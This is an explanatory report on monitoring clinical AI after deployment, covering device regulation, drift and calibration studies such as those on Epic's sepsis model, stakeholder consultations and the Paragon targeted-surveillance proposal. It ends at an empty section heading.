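# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment: what to track, how to enforce it and how to oversee many models

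## Clinical AI, its authorisation and its life after release

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to inform or carry out patient care. Developers fit the model to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, so its accuracy depends on how closely current patients, equipment and clinical practice resemble those in its training data. Patients, equipment and practice change over the years, and developers also update the software. Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated check, by anyone, of how a model behaves in real care and of the effects of its use. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate much clinical AI as medical devices, but hospitals also use a lot of clinical AI that those rules do not cover.

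### Three kinds of clinical AI

Clinical AI began with image reading. PAPNET, a system for rechecking Pap smears, is generally credited as the first AI device to win US approval, in 1995, according to a consultancy's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A typical product now checks CT scans for bleeding in the brain, the task that Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) chose for their monitoring research in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*. A radiologist still reads the scan, but the software's flag may move it up the queue or prompt a second look.

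Risk prediction software takes facts from patient records, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns a probability, for instance that a patient will have a heart attack or deteriorate on the ward. These predictions are hard to score afterwards. If a doctor acts on a high-risk prediction and the patient stays well, the prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the treatment worked.

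Generative AI produces text or conversation. Aidoc, a radiology software company, makes First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts the preliminary report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the tool "breakthrough" status, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status brings priority review but not permission to sell. RecovryAI's patient-facing application received the same status in March 2026. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The agency has since asked for public comment on how it should regulate them. Software that only writes up consultations usually reaches hospitals as administrative or record-keeping software, without FDA review.

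Many generative products, and some image readers, are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model often owned by another company. In that case, the company selling the clinical product may have little say over when the foundation model changes.

### How a device reaches the market

The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for placing a device on the market. In the United States, the FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines what the manufacturer must show before it can sell. Most AI devices fall in Class II and take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in intended use, technology and tested performance. A novel product of low or moderate risk with no suitable comparator can go through De Novo classification,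 after which later products may cite it as their comparator. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed 1,430 US authorisations up to the end of 2025 and found 1,376 by 510(k), 37 by De Novo and 17 by premarket approval.

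The European Union has no central agency that reviews most devices. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, which includes a clinical evaluation. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) then audits the file and the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the Union. In Great Britain, the manufacturer registers the device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The device must carry either the British UKCA mark, for which a UK approved body does the equivalent checks, or the CE mark, which Britain still accepts. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

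Before release, manufacturers of image-reading software mostly test its accuracy on stored scans that experts have already read. Some also measure whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. Far fewer test whether patients end up better off. For *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the US market by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could find only public evidence, and the FDA warns on its device list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that its public summaries leave out most of what a submission may contain. However, companies normally register large outcome trials, so the unpublished material is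 unlikely to include many that the search missed.

The American approach to evaluating medical devices suits hip implants better than software. FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Software outside the US device definition

Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. Four conditions apply, and a product must meet all of them. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading:

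- The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
- It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- It must support or make recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

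The last condition is there because a doctor who can check the grounds for a recommendation is still the one deciding, which makes the software closer to a textbook than to an instrument. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review interpret the guidance as requiring the software to show the relevant facts about the patient, along with what is known and unknown. The test covers what the manufacturer intends and what the screen displays, but not whether a doctor with forty patients actually reviews the basis for a recommendation.

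Software that reads medical images fails the first condition whatever it displays, so it remains a device. FDA enforces device requirements for some risk prediction software but not all. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, FDA does not expect the manufacturer to apply for review or register the product (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). FDA treats the same software as a device and keeps it under oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if the manufacturer adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

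FDA draws a similar line for generative text. It exercises enforcement discretion over software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary for the report, with a diagnostic suggestion for the radiologist to revise. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device. The two products could look identical on a hospital's screen. FDA has a file on the one that analyses images, and its manufacturer has device duties, including reporting adverse events. The other product may have neither, so any checking is up to the hospital and the vendor. EU law has no matching exclusion for software that a clinician can review.

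### How many there are

IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in FDA's list of authorised AI devices as updated on 4 September 2026, with decisions up to 29 June. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a similar total. For the end of 2025, a trade press figure of 1,451 circulated early in 2026, Lee and Youn counted 1,430 in a copy of the list downloaded on 1 March, and the September version gives 1,433. These counts differ slightly because people use different methods and because FDA adds some authorisations to the list long after the decision.

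Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of authorised devices on any of these counts. Lee and Youn found 1,094 radiology devices among 1,430 (76.5%), and IntuitionLabs found 135 among the 181 that FDA authorised in the first half of 2026. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and has fallen since, as the shares of neurology, anaesthesiology and gastroenterology have grown.

None of these totals is the number of models that might need monitoring. Each newly authorised version of an old product is a separate entry, which raises the count. The list also leaves models out, because FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms, and it excludes everything outside the device definition. FDA itself says that the list is not comprehensive. An entry also counts the same whether five hundred hospitals use the product or none do.

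### One model from authorisation to update

A hypothetical model flags brain bleeds on head CT scans. Its manufacturer tests it on 1,000 stored scans, 400 of which show a bleed. Radiologists have confirmed the right answer for each scan, which is called its label. The model flags 380 of the 400 bleeds, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 95%. It also flags 30 of the 600 scans without a bleed. Of its 410 flags, 380 are correct, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 93%. FDA reviewers see these results and how the manufacturer chose the scans, while hospitals see a public summary and any material the sales team provides.

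A hospital buys the model and becomes its deployer, the organisation that puts it into use. Technicians connect it to the image archive and decide where its flags will appear. The hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and finds bleeds in 500 of them, or 5%, compared with 40% in the test set. With the same accuracy as before, the model now flags 475 true bleeds, misses 25, and wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed. Its positive predictive value has dropped to 50% without any fault in the model. The radiologists notice that half the flags are false. The manufacturer may know only that the software is running, unless the contract gives it access to results, and FDA has no information about this hospital.

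The model may also display a probability with each flag. Calibration is how closely these predicted risks match observed rates. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 scans marked "30%" will show a bleed. If the company tuned the probabilities on a test set where bleeds were common, they will be too high in a hospital where bleeds are uncommon, even if the model ranks the scans correctly.

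Two years later the hospital replaces its scanner, and the new machine produces images with a slightly different texture. This is drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, and it may be harmless. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists equipment, scanning protocols and patient populations among the things that change between development and use. A risk model can also drift when its inputs stay the same, for instance when a new treatment means that fewer patients with the same blood results die.

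Here it does harm, because over a year with the new scanner the model catches 425 of the 500 bleeds instead of 475. Sensitivity falls to 85%, and misses rise from 25 to 75. The model also raises fewer false alarms, 285 instead of 475, so its positive predictive value rises from 50% to 60%. A radiologist who judges the model by its flags would therefore think it had improved. The misses are found only if somebody compares the unflagged scans with the radiologists' final reports. Those reports exist, since a radiologist reads every scan, but turning them into labels takes work. Fang and colleagues write that most monitoring of radiology AI still relies on laborious retrospective reviews of small hand-labelled samples. A random sample of 200 of this hospital's scans would contain about ten bleeds, and the model would miss one or two of them, compared with one or none before.

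The manufacturer knows which scanners it tested, but it may not know that the radiology department has a new one, because the department may not think to mention it. Eventually a radiologist complains about a missed bleed. The complaint becomes part of post-market surveillance, in which the manufacturer is legally required to collect and act on experience with a device it has sold.

The company retrains the model with images from the new scanner. In the United States, a significant change to a device generally requires a new submission unless it fits a predetermined change control plan. The plan, which FDA authorises together with the device, lists modifications the manufacturer may make later and how it will assess them. According to an industry analysis from IntuitionLabs, only 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. If the company has a plan that covers new scanners, it can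 test the update as the plan describes and release it.

The hospital receives a new version and a release note. Any accuracy figures it had gathered are for the previous version. Another hospital, which kept its old scanner, receives the same update and has no particular reason to expect it to help. FDA's reviewers approved the plan in advance, but the company ordinarily keeps the results for this update in its own files unless the agency uses its powers to request them.

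If a careful hospital labelled 100 scans a month to check this one model, checking 30 models at 200 hospitals at the same rate would take 600,000 labelled cases a month, and more after every update. For hospitals and regulators, scalable oversight means oversight whose cost grows more slowly than the number of models, sites and versions overseen. AI alignment researchers also use the phrase for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. That problem doesn't arise with the brain-bleed model, because any radiologist can check its answer on a given scan. The difficulty is paying for enough radiologists to do the checking.

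## Why most parties favour monitoring

Most of the regulators, clinicians, manufacturers and patients who have given a view want clinical AI to be monitored after release, even though monitoring is expensive. They argue that tests before release cannot settle how a model will perform in use, because manufacturers test on data from a few sites over a limited period. Other hospitals differ from those sites, and every hospital changes over the years. They add that a fault in a model reaches every hospital that uses it, so it can harm far more patients than one doctor's bad habit.

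In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies on the governance of hospital AI. They cite a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, which kept many of them out of programmes offering extra care. A clinician seeing one patient at a time had little chance of noticing this fault.

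The claim that performance changes covers two problems. A model can do badly at a new hospital from the first day, which is poor transfer, or it can start well and get worse, which is decline over time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) draws the same distinction. A hospital can catch poor transfer with one good local test before it switches the model on, but only repeated checks will catch decline. The best-known failure in the field, a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, is mainly evidence of poor transfer.

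### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, whose electronic record software many US hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. The model calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record every 15 minutes, and staff received an alert when the score crossed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

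Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

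Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in the Michigan study. At these rates, about 70 patients would develop sepsis in 1,000 hospital stays. The model would flag about 23 of them, miss 47 and raise roughly 170 false alarms.

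Part of the gap between this result and Epic's own came from how Epic defined sepsis. It relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The timing of alerts also mattered. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert after that point adds little. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a second Michigan study, from 2024, in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when limited to earlier data.

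Results also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that independent tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found lower and much more variable performance than Epic had published. These comparisons are all between hospitals or between definitions, so they don't show whether the model ever got worse at any one hospital.

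Despite the model's low AUROC, MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported benefits from using it. In a randomised comparison, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. Pharmacists also received the warnings, so the benefit may be due as much to how staff responded as to the score.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic lets each health system retrain it on its own past patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The second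 version triggered the alerts while the first ran silently. The second version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

The new version was better at every site, but the sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. Such patients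 made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had retrained the model locally, so the study does not show how it performs in a hospital that has not retrained it.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan researchers published their criticism of it.

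### Models followed over time

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model between November 2019 and April 2020. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

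The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts does not necessarily mean the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and a good model would also have flagged a larger share of them. The alerts were a problem either way, because nurses were getting more of them when they had the least time to deal with them, and the hospital's response to an alert was designed for bacterial sepsis, not a new virus.

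Some prediction tools also failed on new data during the pandemic. The COVID-19 vulnerability index, a tool for predicting which patients would become seriously ill, had an AUROC of 0.73 on its developers' data. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* reported AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.56 for COVID-19 patients in other databases.

*A Prospective Observational Study* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) found no significant drift in another COVID-19 model during 19 weeks of use. The researchers installed the model, which read chest X-rays, at 12 Minnesota hospitals in November 2020. Its AUROC was 0.70 in the first week and 0.70 again over weeks 8 to 19. They then split the 5,335 images from the later period into four equal groups by date, and the AUROCs were 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, in order. Only 258 of the patients had COVID-19, or about 65 in each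 group, so each group's AUROC has a wide margin of error. For the last group, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 0.83. Chance could easily account for the variation, although a sample this small could also hide a modest decline.

The same model's performance had fallen much more between testing and live use. Before release, its AUROC was above 0.95 on public image collections, 0.80 on recent images from the Minnesota hospitals, and 0.76 and 0.72 at two outside health systems. Some of the drop to 0.70 in live use may reflect harder cases, because the live test covered only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative at the time.

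*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the most direct recent evidence of decline. Kopanitsa followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The study tracked the AUROC and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be. When the slope is below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

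| Model | AUROC before release | AUROC from month 6 | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 30-day risk from CT or MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened first. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. All four models also came to overestimate risk on average. If a ward sends a senior doctor to every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, overestimated risks mean the doctor will visit patients who do not need it, even though the model ranks patients almost as well as before.

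The patients had changed little. Calibration fell mainly when more of the model's inputs, such as recent vital signs, laboratory results and forms completed by staff, were missing or late. For the deterioration model, calibration was about eight times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with patient demographics.

This is one study by one researcher at one organisation, and it covers only models that nobody had updated. Some of the overestimates may be sound predictions of outcomes that timely treatment prevented. The diagnostic model's AUROC barely changed.

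Studies that run models on stored records avoid the problem of staff reacting to predictions, but they miss problems with live data feeds. Guan and colleagues describe several such studies. Seven models of acute kidney injury ranked patients equally well throughout nine years, but their calibration drifted. Four models that predicted deaths in hospital, tested on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records, stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Five models of heart surgery risk also got worse on UK data from 2012 to 2019.

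Products built on foundation models can change even when nothing at the hospital does. Guan and colleagues report that when researchers gave GPT-4, now an old model, the same radiology training exam twice, several months apart, its answers to 25.5% of the questions changed. A different answer is not always worse, and such models can vary between two runs on the same day. Even so, accuracy on the first test would be a poor guide to accuracy on the second.

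*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) points out that models can degrade over time but will not necessarily do so. The often-quoted figure of 91% is the share that degraded in a test of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, and the paper notes that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. There is less evidence for repeated checks than for testing a model locally before use. The evidence for repeated checks is strongest for calibration, which worsened in most of the longer studies, and for the weeks after an abrupt change in patients or data. It gives little reason to check every model equally often.

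### Who asked for monitoring in the UK

The fullest recent record of what different groups want comes from the United Kingdom. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. A public call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. According to MHRA (2026), 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, and the rest did not say. Of the individuals, 59% were patients, members of the public or healthcare professionals. Of the organisations, 37% were industry bodies or healthcare providers, and 62% did not develop AI products.

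HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports that, among all respondents combined, 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. Respondents rated data governance, transparency and clinical evidence separately, so the 73% does not cover those areas. The 65% comes from a question about whether the framework is sufficient for post-market surveillance, so it may include people who want a different kind of surveillance, not just more of it.

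Between 61% and 68% of each main group, including industry, found the framework insufficient on surveillance. The groups disagreed much more about whether the rules are too strict. Among patients and the public, 77% called the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. A company can want both easier entry to the market and closer monitoring afterwards without contradiction, and several industry responses asked for roughly that.

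Respondents chose to take part, and people who answer a six-week consultation on AI regulation are likely to have a stake in it or a strong opinion, so the percentages cannot show what share of the British public, or of British doctors, wants more monitoring. Every question was optional, so fewer than 761 respondents may have answered each one. The responses are better evidence of which arguments each group makes and where the groups disagree. Industry's answer on surveillance carries some weight because companies would pay part of the cost. But the industry group also included the bodies that certify devices, which might earn fees from extra assessments.

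In a separate exercise in March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, a charity, worked with Ipsos UK to consult 75 members of the public who had not volunteered an opinion to the regulator. Over three workshops, held at three locations in England and Wales, participants heard from experts, worked through real uses of AI and discussed what would make regulation trustworthy. They supported closer scrutiny of higher-risk tools, quicker routes for lower-risk ones, and continuous monitoring to make sure that tools stay safe. Seventy-five people are too few to give reliable percentages, and the choice of experts and examples can influence such a group. Still, their conclusions suggest that people continue to support monitoring after discussing the trade-offs properly, which a survey cannot test.

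In discussions with 117 participants from 31 organisations, healthcare professionals described difficulty tracking performance over time, poor recording of near misses and a lack of resources for continuous oversight.

### What the agreement leaves undecided

It is easy to agree that someone should monitor clinical AI when the agreement doesn't specify who. The first difficulty is cost. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts Epic's second version to test it locally, but their own study drew on specialists in medical informatics at large health systems. Many hospitals have nobody to do this work, and Conteh and colleagues count unequal capacity for governance among the main gaps in US oversight. If the manufacturer paid instead, it would probably raise its price to cover the cost, and it would be judging its own product. Respondents to the UK call for evidence mostly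 wanted shared responsibility, but they disagreed about whether the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer should be liable when AI contributes to harm.

Access to data is harder to agree on. A manufacturer cannot count missed cases without the hospital's records. In the UK responses, 82% of patients and members of the public found the rules on data governance and privacy insufficient, while 48% of industry respondents found them sufficient. Some respondents said that post-market surveillance should not become a way for companies to obtain confidential records. One partial answer is to share results instead of records. In the four-system sepsis study, each site analysed its own patients and the researchers combined only the findings. That works when every site has analysts and uses the same definition of sepsis.

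Somebody also has to be able to stop a model. Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts in 2020 because it controlled its own copy of the software, but it had no power over other hospitals using it. A manufacturer may be able to withdraw a model everywhere, but it has a commercial reason to wait. Regulators can act against medical devices, and UK proposals would strengthen their powers, but much clinical AI falls outside the device rules. Switching a model off can also be risky. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, because by then they depended on the alerts for patient care.

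## The case for existing duties and targeted surveillance

Device companies argue that manufacturers are already required to monitor clinical AI. US rules require manufacturers to collect information on how their devices perform in use, investigate failures and correct the causes, including for devices that use AI. Most of the industry wants regulators to rely on those duties and add surveillance only where a model's likelihood of failure and the harm that would result are high enough to justify the cost.

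### What the quality system requires

A quality management system is the set of written procedures a manufacturer uses to design, make and monitor its products. Since 2 February 2026, a US manufacturer's system has had to meet ISO 13485, an international standard. According to FDA's inspection manual, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), regulators elsewhere use the same requirements, so a company can run much the same system for several markets.

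Four of the standard's requirements matter most once a device is in use:

- The manufacturer must collect feedback on whether the device meets its requirements, including from customers who already have it.
- It must review complaints and investigate any possible failure to meet the device's specifications, unless it has already investigated a similar one.
- It must control products that fall short of their specifications, even after delivery.
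- It must find the causes of failures, act to stop them recurring and check that the action worked.

The manufacturer must also report to FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The same applies when it corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a device is "adulterated" if its manufacturer breaks any applicable quality-system requirement. FDA can then act against the device and the people responsible, even if no patient has been harmed.

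When FDA inspects a manufacturer for the first time, its inspectors generally have to cover feedback, complaints, faulty products and corrective action. On a routine return visit, they choose at least one topic from the group that includes these four, so they may not look at complaint handling.

The rule requires each company to have a system "appropriate for its specific device(s)", and supporters see this flexibility as its main strength. The makers of a sepsis model and a brain-bleed detector need different feedback, and each is better placed than a regulator to decide what to collect. The rule allows companies to look for problems before complaints arrive, but it doesn't specify how often they must measure sensitivity or at how many hospitals.

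### From a wrong output to a fix

In the hypothetical brain-bleed case, the model's sensitivity fell from 95% to 85% after the hospital replaced its scanner, and a radiologist eventually complained about a missed bleed. The company's staff should first record the complaint, including the device's name and identifier, the date, the radiologist's contact details and what went wrong. They then decide whether the miss is serious enough to report to FDA. Under the previous quality rule, FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) told inspectors to begin every inspection with the complaint system and to expect a designated person or department to review each complaint.

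The next step, investigation, is harder for an AI model than for a cracked hip implant. The model missed 5% of bleeds in its original tests, so a single miss is expected under its specifications. An investigator could rerun the scan, get the same wrong answer, conclude that the model is performing within its known error rate and close the complaint. A better investigator would ask which scanner produced the image, look for complaints from other hospitals with that scanner, and request more scans from it. The standard requires manufacturers to analyse their feedback for trends, which should encourage the second approach. The exemption for similar complaints could discourage it, even though repeated complaints are the evidence of a statistical fault.

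If the company finds that the model misses 15% of bleeds on the new scanner, it has to contain the problem before fixing the model. It might tell hospitals with that scanner to stop relying on the model, and report this correction to FDA. It then retrains the model, tests it on images from the new scanner, and releases the update under its change control plan or after a new submission. Finally, it checks that the updated model misses fewer bleeds, and records any reply it sends to the radiologist.

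Every step here depends on a complaint to the company. The radiologist reads each scan anyway and can correct a missed bleed in the report within seconds, whereas complaining takes time and does nothing for that patient.

### FDA's 2025 request and the replies

In September 2025 FDA asked how people were measuring the performance of AI devices in real use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) was explicitly not a draft policy. The agency most wanted to hear about methods already working at scale in clinical settings, and it grouped its questions under six topics:

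- performance metrics and indicators, including the period over which to judge them
- methods and infrastructure for evaluation in real use, including the balance between human review and automated checks
- sources of data after release, and how to deal with gaps and poor quality
- the triggers for a closer look, and the response when performance degrades
- how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time
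- other practices, along with barriers, incentives and privacy

FDA received more than 100 comments by the December deadline, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. AdvaMed, a large trade association for device companies, advised the agency "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", as quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. AdvaMed argued that duplicate or overly detailed rules could harm patient safety as well as innovation, and that no single approach to monitoring would suit every device. It has separately opposed sending devices to outside laboratories for continuing evaluation. Its objections, listed in 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*, include cost, data security and evaluators who may not understand the device.

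The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed the relevant clauses of ISO 13485 and said that special monitoring requirements should apply only in special circumstances. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, agreed that FDA should build on quality systems and risk management, and said manufacturers already collect and assess data from real use, including device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, also favoured the existing framework, but said FDA's tools should include mandatory post-market studies of high-risk devices. FDA can already order such studies for some devices under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

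Hospitals partly agreed. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks for monitoring that matches risk and fits FDA's existing processes, because a separate framework could add redundant work. However, the association also wants vendor standards that set performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users how the product is performing. It suggested that FDA could require anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's class. These measures go well beyond what AdvaMed proposed and would put most of the work on manufacturers.

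Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, wrote that when an AI device goes wrong, patients experience extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Complaints and injury reports rarely capture these effects, so a manufacturer could meet its present duties without learning of them.

### The Paragon proposal

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to say which devices need more than the existing duties. It is a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health policy think tank that favours market-based reform. Brian Blase, who had advised the first Trump White House on health policy, founded the institute in 2021. Coleman and Pencina start with unpredictability, by which they mean that a device may give different outputs for the same input, either straight away or months later. They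 would add surveillance only where unpredictability coincides with a medium or high risk of harm to patients. Kev Coleman is a research fellow at Paragon, and Michael Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health, a large health system, so the proposal is not purely an industry view.

To sort devices, they ask six questions. They cover the type of model, whether it goes on learning after release, whether its training data included artificial cases, whether those data resembled the patients it serves, whether users can type ambiguous requests into it, and whether its design makes outputs vary. The answers point to one of three levels:

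| Level | Main candidates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safety practices | Devices with low risk or stable outputs | Hospitals adapt their incident reporting and outcome checks to record AI problems |
| Periodic revalidation | Riskier devices that keep learning from new data | The manufacturer repeats the tests it ran for FDA |
| Performance monitoring | Riskier devices whose design makes outputs vary, such as language models | Hospitals continuously track errors in real use |

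The manufacturer would revalidate the device one, three, six and twelve months after a hospital installs it, and then once a year. It would run the tests with the hospital's agreement and share the results with it. This takes little work because the test cases already have labels. If a brain-bleed model that kept learning had caught 380 of the 400 bleeds in its original test and now caught only 350, the manufacturer would know within hours that the model had got worse.

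The same test would have missed the scanner problem. That model had not changed, so it would again flag the same 380 bleeds in the test and pass, while missing 75 of the 500 bleeds at the hospital. Repeating an old test can detect a change in the model, but not a change in the hospital. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own cases, which would close this gap, but they acknowledge that doing so gives up the reduction in labour and expertise.

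Performance monitoring uses real cases. At a minimum, hospitals would track false positives and false negatives. For language models, errors would also include invented references, plausible but false claims, and accurate answers to the wrong question. Someone would have to establish the right answer in each case, but the proposal gives little detail about who. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026, so this level of monitoring would probably cover few authorised devices at first.

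Results from all three levels would go into a registry shared by hospitals that use the same device. Software agents would read each hospital's records, starting with existing safety reports, and send only anonymised totals. If errors rose at one hospital out of forty, the hospital and the manufacturer would look for a local cause, such as new equipment or different patients. A rise at most of the hospitals would suggest a problem with the model. To spare FDA false alarms, hospitals and the manufacturer would review problems first and pass on only those that came from the device. The manufacturer would therefore help decide what FDA sees, even though it has an interest in blaming the hospital.

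The scheme is voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits and reputational damage to persuade companies to join, and they suggest also offering lower liability or an easier route through FDA review. They accept that the registry needs wide participation to find meaningful signals, but a company that suspects its product is performing badly has the least reason to volunteer.

### What the supporting arguments assume

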